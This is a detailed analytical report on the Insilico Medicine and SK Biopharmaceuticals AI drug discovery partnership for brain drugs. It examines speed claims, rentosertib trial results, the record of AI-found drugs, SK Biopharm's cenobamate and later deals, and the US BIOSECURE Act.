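Brain drugs carry extra risks. A drug with a low Kp,uu needs a higher dose, which exposes the rest of the body to more of it. Any brain drug can also cause sedation, confusion or seizures by acting on the wrong protein in the brain. Insilico's early animal studies should catch some of these problems before the company names a candidate, but they will miss rare ones.

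### "Advanced new modalities"

Neither company has explained the "advanced new modalities" that Zhavoronkov mentioned, but SK Biopharm's investment in protein degraders suggests one possibility.

One end of a degrader usually binds the target, and the other binds the cell's disposal machinery. One molecule can destroy many copies of the target, one after another, so a low level of the drug in the brain might be enough. But many degraders weigh 700 daltons or more, well above the 500 at which CNS MPO gives no points for size. Even so, the American company Arvinas reported in 2025 that its degrader ARV-102, a pill, lowered the amount of its target protein in volunteers' spinal fluid.

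Antibodies are far larger, at about 150,000 daltons, and very little of an ordinary one gets into the brain. Some companies attach a part that lets one of the barrier's transport systems carry the antibody across. Doctors inject tofersen, the ALS drug, into the spinal fluid, which bypasses the barrier. SK Biopharm's radiopharmaceuticals seem the least likely fit, since they are mainly cancer treatments and radiation would be hard to justify in a long-lasting immune disease.

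Most or all of the work will probably involve small molecules. Insilico presents Chemistry42 as a small-molecule platform, and ISM8969, its one public example of a brain drug that it designed and took into human trials, is a pill. The phrase probably leaves room for other types of drug in case a target has no pocket that a small molecule can fill. If the partners switch to a degrader or an antibody, Insilico's usual timeline would be a poor guide, because it appears to be based mainly on small-molecule programs.

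## What Insilico's results so far show

Insilico has named more than 30 preclinical candidates, and one of its drugs, rentosertib, improved lung function in a small trial. The company works fast in the laboratory, but there is much less evidence that its drugs help patients, and so far none of it concerns brain disease.

### Where the speed figures come from

Insilico's claim of 12 to 18 months per candidate rests largely on records it released in early 2025. The records covered 22 candidates named between 2021 and 2024, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*. On average, each candidate took about 13 months and 70 synthesized molecules. The fastest, a cancer drug developed with Fosun Pharma, took nine months. Rentosertib took 18 months and 78 molecules, according to RTTNews' *Insilico Medicine Debuts on HKEX as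 First AI-Driven Biotech Under Chapter 8.05*.

Insilico compiled these figures itself, and they cover only programs that produced a candidate. The company does not appear to have said how many programs ended without one. If ten programs had each run for 18 months and found nothing, alongside the 22 that succeeded, Insilico would have spent about 21 months of program time per candidate, not 13.

The conventional figure is also uncertain. Insilico has used both 2.5 to 4 years and 4.5 years, and the 2026 review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives 3 to 5 years. The 4.5-year figure probably comes from a model that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010. If so, Insilico is comparing its recent work with the industry as it was more than 15 years ago.

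The choice of targets also affects speed. In its annual report, Insilico Medicine lists programs against GLP-1R, CDK4 and Nav1.8, which are already the targets of approved drugs for obesity, breast cancer and pain. Chemists working on such targets can study molecules that are known to work, so they should be faster than an average that includes unfamiliar proteins. However, Insilico counts time from target discovery, while Paul and colleagues' 4.5 years begins after the target has been chosen. This difference makes Insilico's claim more impressive for a new target like rentosertib's, but it hardly matters for a well-known one.

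Thirteen months is much shorter than even the shortest baseline of 2.5 years, so Insilico probably saves a year or more on a typical program. It may struggle to maintain those savings as it takes on more partners. 甄 reports that Ren told investors in August that staff shortages had already forced the company to turn down some projects.

### What the saving amounts to

Paul and colleagues allowed nine years for the safety studies, three phases of trials and regulatory review that follow the choice of a candidate. Adding those nine years to each baseline shows how much of the total development time Insilico would save.

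| Conventional time to a candidate | Conventional time to approval | Saved by taking 12 to 18 months | Share of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 11.5 years | 12 to 18 months | 9% to 13% |
| 4 years | 13 years | 30 to 36 months | 19% to 23% |
| 4.5 years | 13.5 years | 36 to 42 months | 22% to 26% |

SK Biopharm's estimate is more cautious than Insilico's. The company expects to find candidates in nearly 50% less time than with traditional methods, according to Herald Business. Its research head expects the work to take two years instead of 4.5, which would save 30 months, or 19% of the development path. Two years is longer than any average Insilico has claimed, but that seems sensible for drugs that must reach the brain.

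A company that saves time early in development can easily lose it later. Rentosertib reached human testing 30 months after the project began, according to *AI Meets IPF*, a 2025 post from the Insilico team. But nearly two years passed between the first Phase 2a results, in November 2024, and the first Phase 3 patient, in September 2026. That gap used up more than half of the three years Insilico had saved against the 4.5-year baseline.

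The project began around 2019, and Insilico expects Phase 3 data in 2029 at the earliest. If preparing the application takes another year, rentosertib would take at least 11 years to reach the market. An earlier Insilico post, *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, criticized traditional drug discovery for often taking more than 10 years.

### Candidates, clearances and missing programs

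| Date | Preclinical candidates named since 2021 | Cleared for human trials |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 22 | 10 |
| 27 March 2026 | 28 | Not given |
| 22 June 2026 | 31 | 13 |
| Late August 2026 | 33 | Not given |

Insilico has named at least one more since August. On 4 December it announced ISM3167, a pill that activates a receptor called APJ, in Insilico Medicine's *AI Against Aging Target* (2026). A day earlier it had announced the first human dose of another drug, ISM9528, in Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药， 创始人兼CEO作为健康受试者参与该探索性研究* (2026). Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, took part in this exploratory study as a healthy volunteer, but his participation is little evidence of whether the drug works.

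Clearances are a better measure than the number of candidates, because a regulator grants clearances, while Insilico itself decides when a compound is good enough to call a candidate.

By that measure the record is mixed. Insilico had named 22 candidates by the end of 2024, and 13 of its candidates, including any named later, had clearance in June 2026. At least nine of the 22 therefore still had no clearance about 18 months later, although the safety studies usually take about a year. Some may be waiting for money or a partner, and others may have been dropped.

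Insilico told Fierce Biotech that every candidate had advanced to the formal safety studies, except those it had "voluntarily discontinued for strategic reasons". This exception makes the 100% success rate hard to interpret, because a company can cite "strategic reasons" when a competitor is ahead or to hide that a molecule was mediocre.

Insilico does not appear to publish a list of candidates that it or its partners have dropped. Its March pipeline chart showed 22 programs, at least six fewer than the candidates it had named. The chart covers only "selected" programs, so the others may still be active. Insilico notes that progress on drugs it has licensed out depends on the partner's plans, and a partner can leave a drug untouched for years without formally returning it.

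Two of Insilico's partners have started clinical trials of its drugs. Stemline Therapeutics has given the cancer drug ISM9682 to its first patient, which earned Insilico a milestone payment. TaiGen Biotechnology has begun a Phase 1 trial of ISM4808 for anemia caused by kidney disease. Both companies thought the molecules were worth the cost of a trial, but it is too early for either trial to show a benefit.

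### Rentosertib's first test in patients

Rentosertib is the best test of Insilico's approach so far, because the company used its software both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason and patients gradually lose the ability to breathe. It blocks TNIK, an enzyme that researchers had long studied, mainly in cancer, before Insilico connected it with lung scarring.

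After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial in 71 patients in China. Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Patients took one of three doses or a placebo, assigned at random, for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which each patient was taking. Patients could stay on their usual IPF medicines.

The main aim was to test safety, so the researchers counted patients who had an adverse event, meaning any new medical problem during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it.

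| Group | Patients | Patients with an adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Placebo | 17 | 12 (71%) |

These rates are similar, but with groups this small, only a very large difference would show. Liver toxicity and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, according to the trade site Drug Discovery and Development. The review *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also mentions low potassium. The existing IPF drugs nintedanib and pirfenidone can harm the liver too, so combining them with Insilico's drug may be part of the problem, but settling that will take a larger trial.

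The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. FVC usually falls steadily in IPF. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 milliliters (mL) on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. *TechBio 3.0* compares the gain with about 80 mL, the threshold for a change that matters to patients.

The uncertainty is large, though. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and -116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. The difference between the groups is 118.7 mL, with a 95% interval, roughly calculated from those two, that runs from about 10 mL in favor of placebo to about 250 mL in favor of the drug. So the result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, even before any correction for testing three doses.

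There are other reasons for caution. Patients who took 30 mg twice a day did less well than those who took 60 mg once a day, though both groups got the same total amount of drug. Higher peak levels in the blood may help, or the difference could be chance. In November 2024, Insilico first announced a loss of 62.3 mL in the placebo group, about three times the loss in the later published paper. The gap between drug and placebo was therefore about a quarter smaller in the paper.

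The results for quality of life were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported less trouble with coughing. The trial also lasted only twelve weeks, which is short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico planned a similar American trial with 60 patients, but the evidence of benefit published so far comes from China.

The rentosertib trial was randomized and blinded, and it found a plausible benefit, which is more than most AI drug companies can show. The results justified a larger trial but could not establish that the drug works.

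### The Phase 3 trial

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The trial is due to enroll 320 people at 47 Chinese hospitals and compare rentosertib with placebo for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). The trial's main measure is the yearly rate of decline in FVC, and its most important secondary measure is the time until the disease first clearly worsens.

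In the Phase 3 trial *ALOFT-IPF*, Bristol Myers Squibb tested its drug admilparant in about 1,255 people with IPF (Johnson, 2026). The lower of two doses slowed the loss of lung capacity over a year by a statistically significant amount, but the higher dose's effect was not significant. Rentosertib's best result came from a group of 18 patients, while admilparant's results did not follow a consistent pattern across doses even with more than 400 patients in each group.

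A trial of 320 patients can still succeed if rentosertib works about as well as nintedanib. If half the patients get rentosertib and results vary about as much as in nintedanib's trials, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 85 mL a year. Nintedanib's Phase 3 trials found differences of about 94 and 125 mL. The trial might miss a smaller effect that patients would still value.

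Other IPF drugs have failed in Phase 3 after better Phase 2 results. FibroGen's antibody pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 103-patient trial that lasted 48 weeks, four times as long as rentosertib's, but it failed in a 356-patient Phase 3 trial in 2023.

Ren told investors that a success would be a "DeepSeek moment" for AI drug discovery, a reference to the Chinese AI company that surprised the industry in 2025. It would be strong evidence that PandaOmics can find a useful target. It would be weaker evidence that the drug would sell well, because nintedanib and pirfenidone are about to get cheaper as their patents expire. An expert quoted in Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* expected them to be hard to displace for that reason. A success also wouldn't show SK Biopharm whether Insilico can do the same in the brain, where disease is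 harder to treat and drugs are harder to deliver.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The best-known count of results across companies comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at Boston Consulting Group. Their 2024 paper in *Drug Discovery Today* covers drugs from companies built around AI, up to the end of 2023.

| Phase | Finished | Succeeded | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
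|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68% to 97% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

The Phase 1 rate is well above the industry's usual 40% to 65%. One explanation is that AI helps chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or that the body handles badly. But many of the drugs acted on familiar targets, which lowers the risk of unexpected results. Some were existing drugs that companies were testing for a new disease, so their safety was partly known. A young company with few drugs also has a strong reason to move any drug that isn't clearly unsafe into Phase 2.

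Phase 2 is the more important test. The Phase 2 success rate for all drugs was about 29% in the decade to 2020. Four successes out of ten for AI-designed drugs could mean that AI roughly doubles the odds of success, or that it lowers them. Jayatunga and colleagues called the AI rate comparable to the historical average.

### Brain drugs found with AI

The record in brain disease is worse, although it includes only a few drugs. DSP-1181 is the closest parallel to the SK Biopharm deal. The British company Exscientia used AI to design it for the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, as a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 2020 the partners announced that they had found it in less than 12 months, compared with an average of 4.5 years, the same baseline Insilico uses. Sumitomo dropped the drug after Phase 1 because it did not meet the company's criteria. The faster discovery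 let Sumitomo learn this sooner, which has some value.

Ulotaront, a drug for schizophrenia, got much further. The American company PsychoGenics gave mice different compounds, filmed them, and used machine learning to pick out the compounds that affected behavior much as useful psychiatric drugs do. In a Phase 2 trial of 245 patients, symptom scores fell by 17.2 points on ulotaront and 9.7 on placebo. Two Phase 3 trials then failed in 2023. In one, the placebo group improved about twice as much as the placebo group in Phase 2, which made any benefit from the drug hard to detect. Sumitomo blamed this placebo response and may be right, but no method of discovering drugs can prevent such a response.

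Recursion, an American company, used software to analyze images of diseased cells and identified an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. It was safe in a Phase 2 trial of 62 patients, and brain scans after a year suggested that a high dose might shrink the lesions. Longer follow-up did not confirm the effect, and Recursion stopped the program in May 2025.

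Verge Genomics used a method more like PandaOmics. It analyzed human tissue with AI to find a target for ALS, then tested VRG50635, a drug against that target, in patients. It ended the program in December 2024 after the drug showed no benefit.

These four programs used AI for quite different tasks, so their results don't show how well the technology works overall. Most brain drugs fail, however they are found. But these cases give SK Biopharm no reason to assume that a target or molecule chosen with AI will do better than average in the brain.

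### Has one passed Phase 3?

Ren said in August 2026 that no AI-developed drug had finished Phase 3 or won approval. Whether that was right depends mainly on whether zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, counts as AI-developed. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics designed it using software from Schrödinger, and the Japanese drug maker Takeda bought it for $4 billion upfront. In December 2025, Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials.

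The case against counting it is that Schrödinger's software relied heavily on physics to calculate how tightly each molecule would bind, and did not invent molecules the way generative AI does. The target, TYK2, was also well known, and another company's drug against it had been on the market since 2022.

The objection about the target is fair if "AI-discovered" means that AI found both the target and the molecule. By that standard, rentosertib is well ahead of other drugs, and Ren's statement holds. But Insilico also calls many of its own candidates AI-driven when they act on well-known targets, and its Chemistry42 software includes the same kind of physics calculation used to design zasocitinib. If those candidates count, it seems zasocitinib should too. Zasocitinib is probably best described as a computer-designed drug that has passed Phase 3, which supports using software to design molecules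 but not to choose targets.

Baricitinib is another borderline case. In early 2020, the British company BenevolentAI used AI to identify this arthritis drug as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022. The new use helped patients, but AI had no part in creating the molecule.

### Is faster discovery enough?

Critics argue that AI speeds up the early, cheap part of drug development without making drugs more likely to work. Ren replied that AI companies should in theory do better because they combine experience with large amounts of data, while traditional companies rely on experience. Ren accepts that the clinical results needed to settle the question don't exist yet. The theory is reasonable, but it depends on the data being informative about human disease, and data on the brain are particularly weak in this respect.

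The critics also understate what the early stage costs. In Paul and colleagues' model, getting one program to a preclinical candidate costs about $13.5 million, far less than the $150 million for a Phase 3 trial. But a company has to start about 24 programs to get one approved drug. Including failures and the cost of tying up money for years, the total is $1.78 billion per approved drug, and $674 million of that (38%) comes from work before the candidate stage.

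In the model, raising the Phase 2 success rate from 34% to 50% would cut the total cost to about $1.33 billion. A company that cut only discovery costs would have to reduce them by two-thirds to save as much.

Insilico may have managed a cut that large on rentosertib, its best-known program. The company put the cost of getting the drug ready for human trials at about $2 million, according to Fierce Biotech. That figure probably leaves out most of the cost of building the software and of programs that failed. Insilico spent $81.4 million on research and development in 2025, though this also covered clinical trials.

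Cheaper discovery could also help by letting a company test more targets for the same money. If each has a 5% chance of leading to an approved drug, three targets give a 14% chance of at least one success and ten give 40%. But someone still has to pay for the trials, and patients with rare brain diseases are hard to recruit. Ren told investors that simulated patients might one day allow smaller trials, but that this work was still early and exploratory.

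## What SK Biopharmaceuticals brings and what it wants to learn

SK Biopharm will have to run and pay for the human trials of any drug the partners find. It has taken one drug, cenobamate, from discovery in its own laboratory to sale in the United States, but none for neuroimmune disease. It hopes to use the research data to build its own drug design tools.

### After the handover

If the joint research ends when the partners name a candidate, SK Biopharm will probably be responsible for the formal safety studies. In these studies, researchers give the drug to rats and a second species, often dogs or monkeys, and raise the dose until it causes harm. A few weeks of dosing is enough to start Phase 1. A drug that people will take for years normally needs six months of tests in rodents and nine in the other species, plus separate tests of whether it causes cancer. If the drug dampens the immune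 system, regulators also want to know whether it weakens the body's defenses against infection.

SK Biopharm then has to choose which patients to treat, at what stage of disease, and what to measure. Tolebrutinib succeeded in one form of multiple sclerosis and failed in others, so these choices can decide whether a drug is approved. In its application to the FDA, the company must also show that it can make every batch to the same standard.

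SK Biopharm has said it will oversee manufacturing, which would allow it to use contractors. It already relies on the Korean drug maker Dong-A ST to make finished cenobamate and handle its approval and sale in 30 countries, including Korea, Australia and Russia, according to 이 (2026), in *글로벌 직판나선 K-바이오, 최대실적 찍으며 수익성 극대화 본궤도*.

### What cenobamate shows

SK's chemists discovered cenobamate in the early 2000s, and the FDA approved it in November 2019 for adults with seizures that begin in one part of the brain. Krauss and colleagues published the larger of the drug's two main trials in *The Lancet Neurology* in 2020. For 18 weeks, 437 patients who were still having seizures despite other drugs added cenobamate or a placebo to their treatment. On the two higher doses, the median drop in seizures was 55%, compared with 24% on placebo. In the final 12 weeks, 21% of patients on the highest dose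 had no seizures, compared with 1% on placebo.

The company also dealt with a safety problem that could have ended the program. Three people in early studies developed DRESS, a severe drug reaction that causes a rash and inflames internal organs, and one of them died. SK Biopharm then tested a lower starting dose, with increases every two weeks, in 1,339 patients, and none developed DRESS. The FDA accepted that result, although it is still consistent with a risk as high as about 1 in 450. This experience is relevant to neuroimmune drugs, several of which have caused rare liver injuries, but a slower start may not prevent those.

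Cenobamate's American sales were $156.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 26.4% from a year earlier, according to *SK바이오팜, 분기 영업익 1000억 돌파···두 번째 제품 도입·후속 신약 투자 속도* (현, 2026). Sales for the first nine months were $441.3 million, almost as much as in all of 2025. SK Biopharm expects full-year sales to reach the top of its forecast of $550 million to $580 million. That looks cautious, since matching third-quarter sales in the fourth quarter would bring the total to about $598 million.

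About 150 sales and marketing staff in the United States support these sales. Selling the drug directly was expensive at first but is now very profitable. In the third quarter, SK Biopharm's revenue rose 34.8% to 258.4 billion won and its operating profit rose 65.9% to 116.3 billion won, a margin of 45%.

SK's record with cenobamate is strong, but that is only one drug. SK also discovered the narcolepsy drug Sunosi, though Jazz Pharmaceuticals ran its late-stage trials.

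### What carries over from epilepsy

Much of what SK Biopharm learned applies to any brain drug. Its staff know how to judge whether a compound reaches the brain, run trials at many hospitals and prepare an application for the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, which also reviews drugs for multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and ALS. Trials can be very different from one disease to another.

| Trial | Patients | Main measure | Time on treatment |
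|---|---|---|---|
| Cenobamate in epilepsy | 437 | Number of seizures | 18 weeks |
| SAR443820 in ALS | 305 | Physical function | 24 weeks |
| AL002 in early Alzheimer's disease | 381 | Memory and daily functioning | 48 to 96 weeks |
| Tolebrutinib in progressive multiple sclerosis | 1,131 | Lasting increase in disability | About 2.5 years for a typical patient |

Epilepsy patients in these trials have frequent seizures, so researchers can compare each person's count before and during treatment. In progressive multiple sclerosis, researchers have to wait for a patient to get worse and then check months later that the change has lasted. The cenobamate trial totaled about 150 patient-years of treatment, while the tolebrutinib trial totaled about 2,800, and SK Biopharm has not paid for a trial on that larger scale.

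SK Biopharmaceuticals' experience of deciding when to stop a program may also be a poor guide in neuroimmune disease. Seizure tests in mice and rats have helped find many of the epilepsy drugs now in use, so a good result in animals is fairly encouraging for an epilepsy drug, but results in mice have often been misleading for neuroimmune disease.

SK Biopharm's sales representatives already visit some general neurologists who treat both epilepsy and multiple sclerosis. But many people with multiple sclerosis, ALS and Alzheimer's disease are treated at specialist centers, and the company would need staff who know the doctors there. It would also compete with companies such as Roche, which have sold multiple sclerosis drugs for years.

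SK Biopharm can hire people with some of the experience it lacks. In September 2026 it recruited new heads of neuroscience and cancer research and moved more physicians into clinical development, according to 서울신문's *SK바이오팜, 연구부터 상업화까지 글로벌 R＆D 전주기 가속화* (2026). The physicians should help it consider patients' needs earlier in research. People who have run trials in the diseases it chooses would help most.

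### One product and the search for others

American sales of cenobamate came to 223.6 billion won in the third quarter, or 87% of SK Biopharm's revenue. *SK바이오팜, 신약 하나로 연매출 1조 눈앞…美 직판 성과 본격화* (이, 2026) reports that the company, relying on a single drug, is close to its first year of 1 trillion won in revenue. A better competitor or a new safety problem would therefore threaten nearly all of its income. Cenobamate's main American patent is due to expire around 2032, after which cheaper copies could take much of the market.

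SK Biopharm's chief executive, Donghoon Lee, wants to sell several drugs through the American operation. He told reporters in August that the company had nearly bought another product in 2025 but pulled out at the last stage, according to 임 (2026) in *SK바이오팜 '싱글'에서 '멀티'로…1.1조원 베팅 승부수*.

He calls the broader strategy the "East-West Bridge." SK Biopharm looks for promising drugs at biotechnology companies in Korea, China and elsewhere in Asia, and takes them to the United States for trials and sale. It plans to use a base in New Jersey called LINKS, according to 현 (2026), in *이동훈 SK바이오팜 사장 "인실리코는 시작···올해 화두 AI·오픈이노베이션"*. Its Open Innovation Center runs the search. The Insilico partnership is an example of the "Extended R&D Lab" approach that Hwang described. Herald Business reports that it is the center's first drug discovery project to use AI.

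The strategy makes financial sense because early programs are cheap and an additional drug costs less to sell when the sales staff are already in place. But that saving is largest for another epilepsy drug and could be small for a neuroimmune one.

The Insilico partnership also cannot produce a replacement for cenobamate in time. If the partners name a candidate in 2027 or 2028 and the remaining development takes the nine years that Paul and colleagues allowed for, the first drug would reach patients in 2036 or 2037.

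### The data SK Biopharm wants to keep

SK Biopharm will keep three kinds of data from the research, according to NewsTomato's *AI로 영토 넓히는 SK바이오팜…엔비디아 협업 여지* (2026):

- **Molecular designs** are the structures that the software and chemists propose.
- **Comparisons of prediction with experiment** record how far the software was off. It might predict that a compound will work at 20 nM, for example, when the laboratory measures 300 nM.
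- **Structure-activity data** show how each change to a molecule alters what it does. Adding a fluorine atom might double its potency but make it dissolve less well.

SK Biopharm could train a model on these results, use it to choose the next molecules, have chemists make and test them, and add the new results to the training data. Insilico already works this way, and SK Biopharm wants to be able to do it on its own.

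The 180 to 600 molecules expected from three programs are less than 0.1% of the number Chemistry42 uses to judge its designs, but they can still be useful. Within one family of similar molecules, a hundred or so measurements may be enough to train a model that predicts the effect of the next small change. The model mainly helps the program that produced the data, and the chemists may have nearly finished their work by the time it becomes reliable.

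The comparisons with experiment may have more lasting value, because they would help SK Biopharm judge software from Insilico and other suppliers. If the software rates 100 molecules as good and 30 of them prove to be, its true success rate is probably between 21% and 39%. But chemists rarely make designs the software rejects, so SK Biopharm would not learn how many good molecules the software had missed. It could find out by having chemists make some of the rejected designs, though few companies would want to pay for that.

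A model can learn very little about a new target from three drug programs, because the new target's binding pocket may have a different shape and need different chemistry.

They also provide little data on brain entry and toxicity, because companies usually run expensive animal tests only on their best compounds. If ten molecules in each program had a Kp,uu measurement, SK Biopharm would have 30 values, fewer than the smallest published models have used. The data would also not show whether the targets matter in patients.

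In MELLODDY, a much larger European collaboration, ten drug companies trained models on records of more than 21 million molecules without revealing their data to one another. Every company's models improved with the added data, although each addition helped less than the one before. The gains were largest in predicting safety and how the body handles a drug, the areas where SK Biopharm's three programs would supply the fewest measurements.

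SK Biopharm's older epilepsy research may be more useful for predicting whether a drug will enter the brain, since the blood-brain barrier limits drugs for every brain disease. Mook Hyun-sang, a former head of Korea's government drug development program, told NewsTomato that the company probably had little data outside epilepsy and needed to work with others.

The team that would build these models is small but growing. SK Biopharm's AI and digital center had four people in September 2025 and 13 by the end of March 2026, four of them with doctorates. A company official told NewsTomato in August that the center had grown further and that there was no fixed limit on its size.

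SK Biopharm also uses AI outside drug design. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico lands heavily backloaded $2.5B AI drug discovery deal with SK Biopharm* (2026) describes a joint venture with the Brazilian drug maker Eurofarma to detect and predict seizures, and a preliminary agreement with PhnyX Lab to automate some of the work needed to start a trial. The PhnyX Lab project could save time on any drug from the Insilico partnership.

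### The Nvidia hardware

In September 2026, SK Biopharm announced that it had acquired 128 of Nvidia's B200 chips for training and running AI models. 이 (2026) reports in *SK바이오팜, 엔비디아 B200 128장 확보···AI 신약개발 인프라 키운다* that together the chips can do 576 quadrillion calculations a second at the low precision suited to AI. The company plans to develop foundation models, which are large general models that it can adapt to many tasks in biology and health care. Having its own machines should also help keep its research data secure.

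Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that chips of this generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. At that price, 128 chips would cost about $4 million to $5 million, excluding servers and cooling, which is close to the upfront payment to Insilico.

SK Biopharm doesn't need this much computing power for the Insilico data, because one ordinary computer can train a simple model on 600 molecules in minutes. The chips are more useful for training models on large public collections of proteins and molecules. SK Biopharm could then adjust those models with its own results. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 in under two weeks on 128 processor cores, each much slower than a B200. SK Biopharm therefore has enough hardware for ambitious work and is more likely to run short of good data and experienced staff.

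### Two later deals

On 26 August 2026, two months after the Insilico deal, SK Biopharm made a far larger commitment when it agreed to license opakalim, an epilepsy drug, from the American company Biohaven. Opakalim opens Kv7 potassium channels, which calm overactive neurons. Ezogabine, an older drug that opened the same channels, reduced seizures but could discolor the skin and eyes, and GSK stopped selling it in 2017. SK Biopharm hopes to launch opakalim in 2029, and the drug's patent lasts until 2039.

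Jensen (2026) reports in *Biohaven trades cash for ‘upside’ with $795M epilepsy drug deal* that Biohaven was running short of money after several failures and that one analyst called the sale "surprising." A seller short of cash may accept a lower price for a good drug, but it may also be more willing to sell a doubtful one.

Two weeks later, the FDA placed a partial hold on opakalim's trials. *SK바이오팜, 뇌전증 신약 '오파칼림' 美 임상 부분 보류* (전, 2026) reported that the agency wanted more data on a toxic effect in animals. Biohaven had to stop enrolling new patients but could continue treating those already in the trials. SK Biopharm had known about the finding before it signed. Its outside experts thought the effect was probably specific to rodents, and the company said it had seen no related harm in more than 1,200 people. Even so, *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven’s epilepsy drug* (Alvarado, 2026)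 reported that the hold affects a study some analysts consider necessary for approval.

Lee (2026), in *SK biopharmaceuticals says $400 mil. opakalim payment awaits FDA hold resolution*, reported that SK Biopharm had not yet paid and that the companies had discussed waiting until the FDA lifted the hold. But the FDA took longer than they expected, and they decided to complete the deal anyway to reduce the risk to the transaction, according to 현 (2026), in *SK바이오팜, 오파칼림 도입 막바지···"FDA 임상 보류와 별개"*. Biohaven (2026) announced the closing on 3 December.

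SK Biopharm paid $350 million at closing and owes another $50 million a year later. It could owe up to $395 million more in milestone payments, some of them to opakalim's original developer, Knopp Biosciences. The two companies will share any extra costs of the hold, according to *SK바이오팜, 뇌전증 신약 '오파칼림' 기술도입 완료* (전, 2026). The first payment was about 1.7 times SK Biopharm's operating profit for the first nine months of 2026.

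SK Biopharm might have learned much more about the drug by waiting a little longer. RISE3, a Phase 3 trial that has finished enrolling patients, could have its first results by the end of 2026, according to *임상 불확실성에도 1조 베팅... SK바이오팜이 오파칼림을 택한 이유* (황, 2026). By closing the deal before then, the company secured the drug but took on the risk of a bad result.

The other deal, announced on 17 September, was much smaller. 황 (2026) reported in *SK바이오팜, 최대 4300억 규모 파킨슨병 신약 후보물질 도입* that SK Biopharm licensed an early Parkinson's program from the Korean company 1ST Biotherapeutics. The drug is a pill that blocks two enzymes, LRRK2 and c-Abl, and is meant to slow the disease rather than only relieve symptoms. Human genetic evidence supports the program, since some inherited cases of Parkinson's involve overactive LRRK2. 1ST is still choosing a preclinical candidate.

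| Deal | Stage at signing | Upfront payment | Headline value | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico | Three targets, no preclinical candidate | $4.5 million | $2,572.5 million | 0.2% |
| 1ST Biotherapeutics | One program, no preclinical candidate | About $1.8 million, plus $2.2 million for shares | About $315 million | 0.6% |
| Opakalim | Late-stage trials | $400 million, of which $350 million is paid | $795 million | 50% |

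The headline values of the deals are a poor guide to SK Biopharm's priorities. The Insilico deal has by far the largest headline value, at 5.6 times the company's 2025 revenue, but accounts for only about 1% of the upfront money in the three deals. Its upfront payment is $1.5 million per target, slightly less than SK Biopharm paid 1ST for one program. Opakalim cost so much more because it is close to the market and SK Biopharm already sells to the doctors who would prescribe it.

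The deals will also compete for staff and money. SK Biopharm plans to seek permission in 2027 for human trials of two or three new drugs. These drugs are unlikely to come from the Insilico partnership, which is at too early a stage. If opakalim succeeds, its income could help pay for the Insilico programs. If it fails, SK Biopharm may have to cut back, and early research would be the easiest to cut first.

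### American rules on Chinese biotechnology

Insilico does much of its laboratory work in mainland China. None of the American rules described here stops SK Biopharm from hiring Insilico, but some could complicate the arrangement.

The most important is the BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. It bars federal agencies from contracting with a business that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to perform the contract, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026). It also restricts federal grants, but it does not prohibit private companies from working with Chinese laboratories.

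An earlier version of the bill named five companies, including the Chinese contract researcher WuXi AppTec and the gene-sequencing company BGI, but not Insilico. The final law names none, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). The White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish the first list of companies the law covers, according to the National Law Review. The list can include biotechnology companies on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, as well as others that are under the control or influence of a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. It is unclear whether Insilico will be included.

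Even a listing might not affect the partnership much. SK Biopharm would have a problem if it used Insilico's services to fulfill a federal contract, such as one to supply medicines to veterans' hospitals. Discovery work that ended years before the contract may not count as such use, though the government has yet to issue guidance. The law covers research on biological materials, including data storage, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Insilico's tests on cells and animals seem to fit that description better than its computer design of chemical compounds.

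The timing also helps. Morrison Foerster (2025) calculated that the restrictions could take up to 970 days from signing, or until August 2028, to apply to companies on the military list. The partners may have named their first candidates by then. SK Biopharm would still need to know which outside laboratories Insilico hires, because one of them could be on the list even if Insilico is not.

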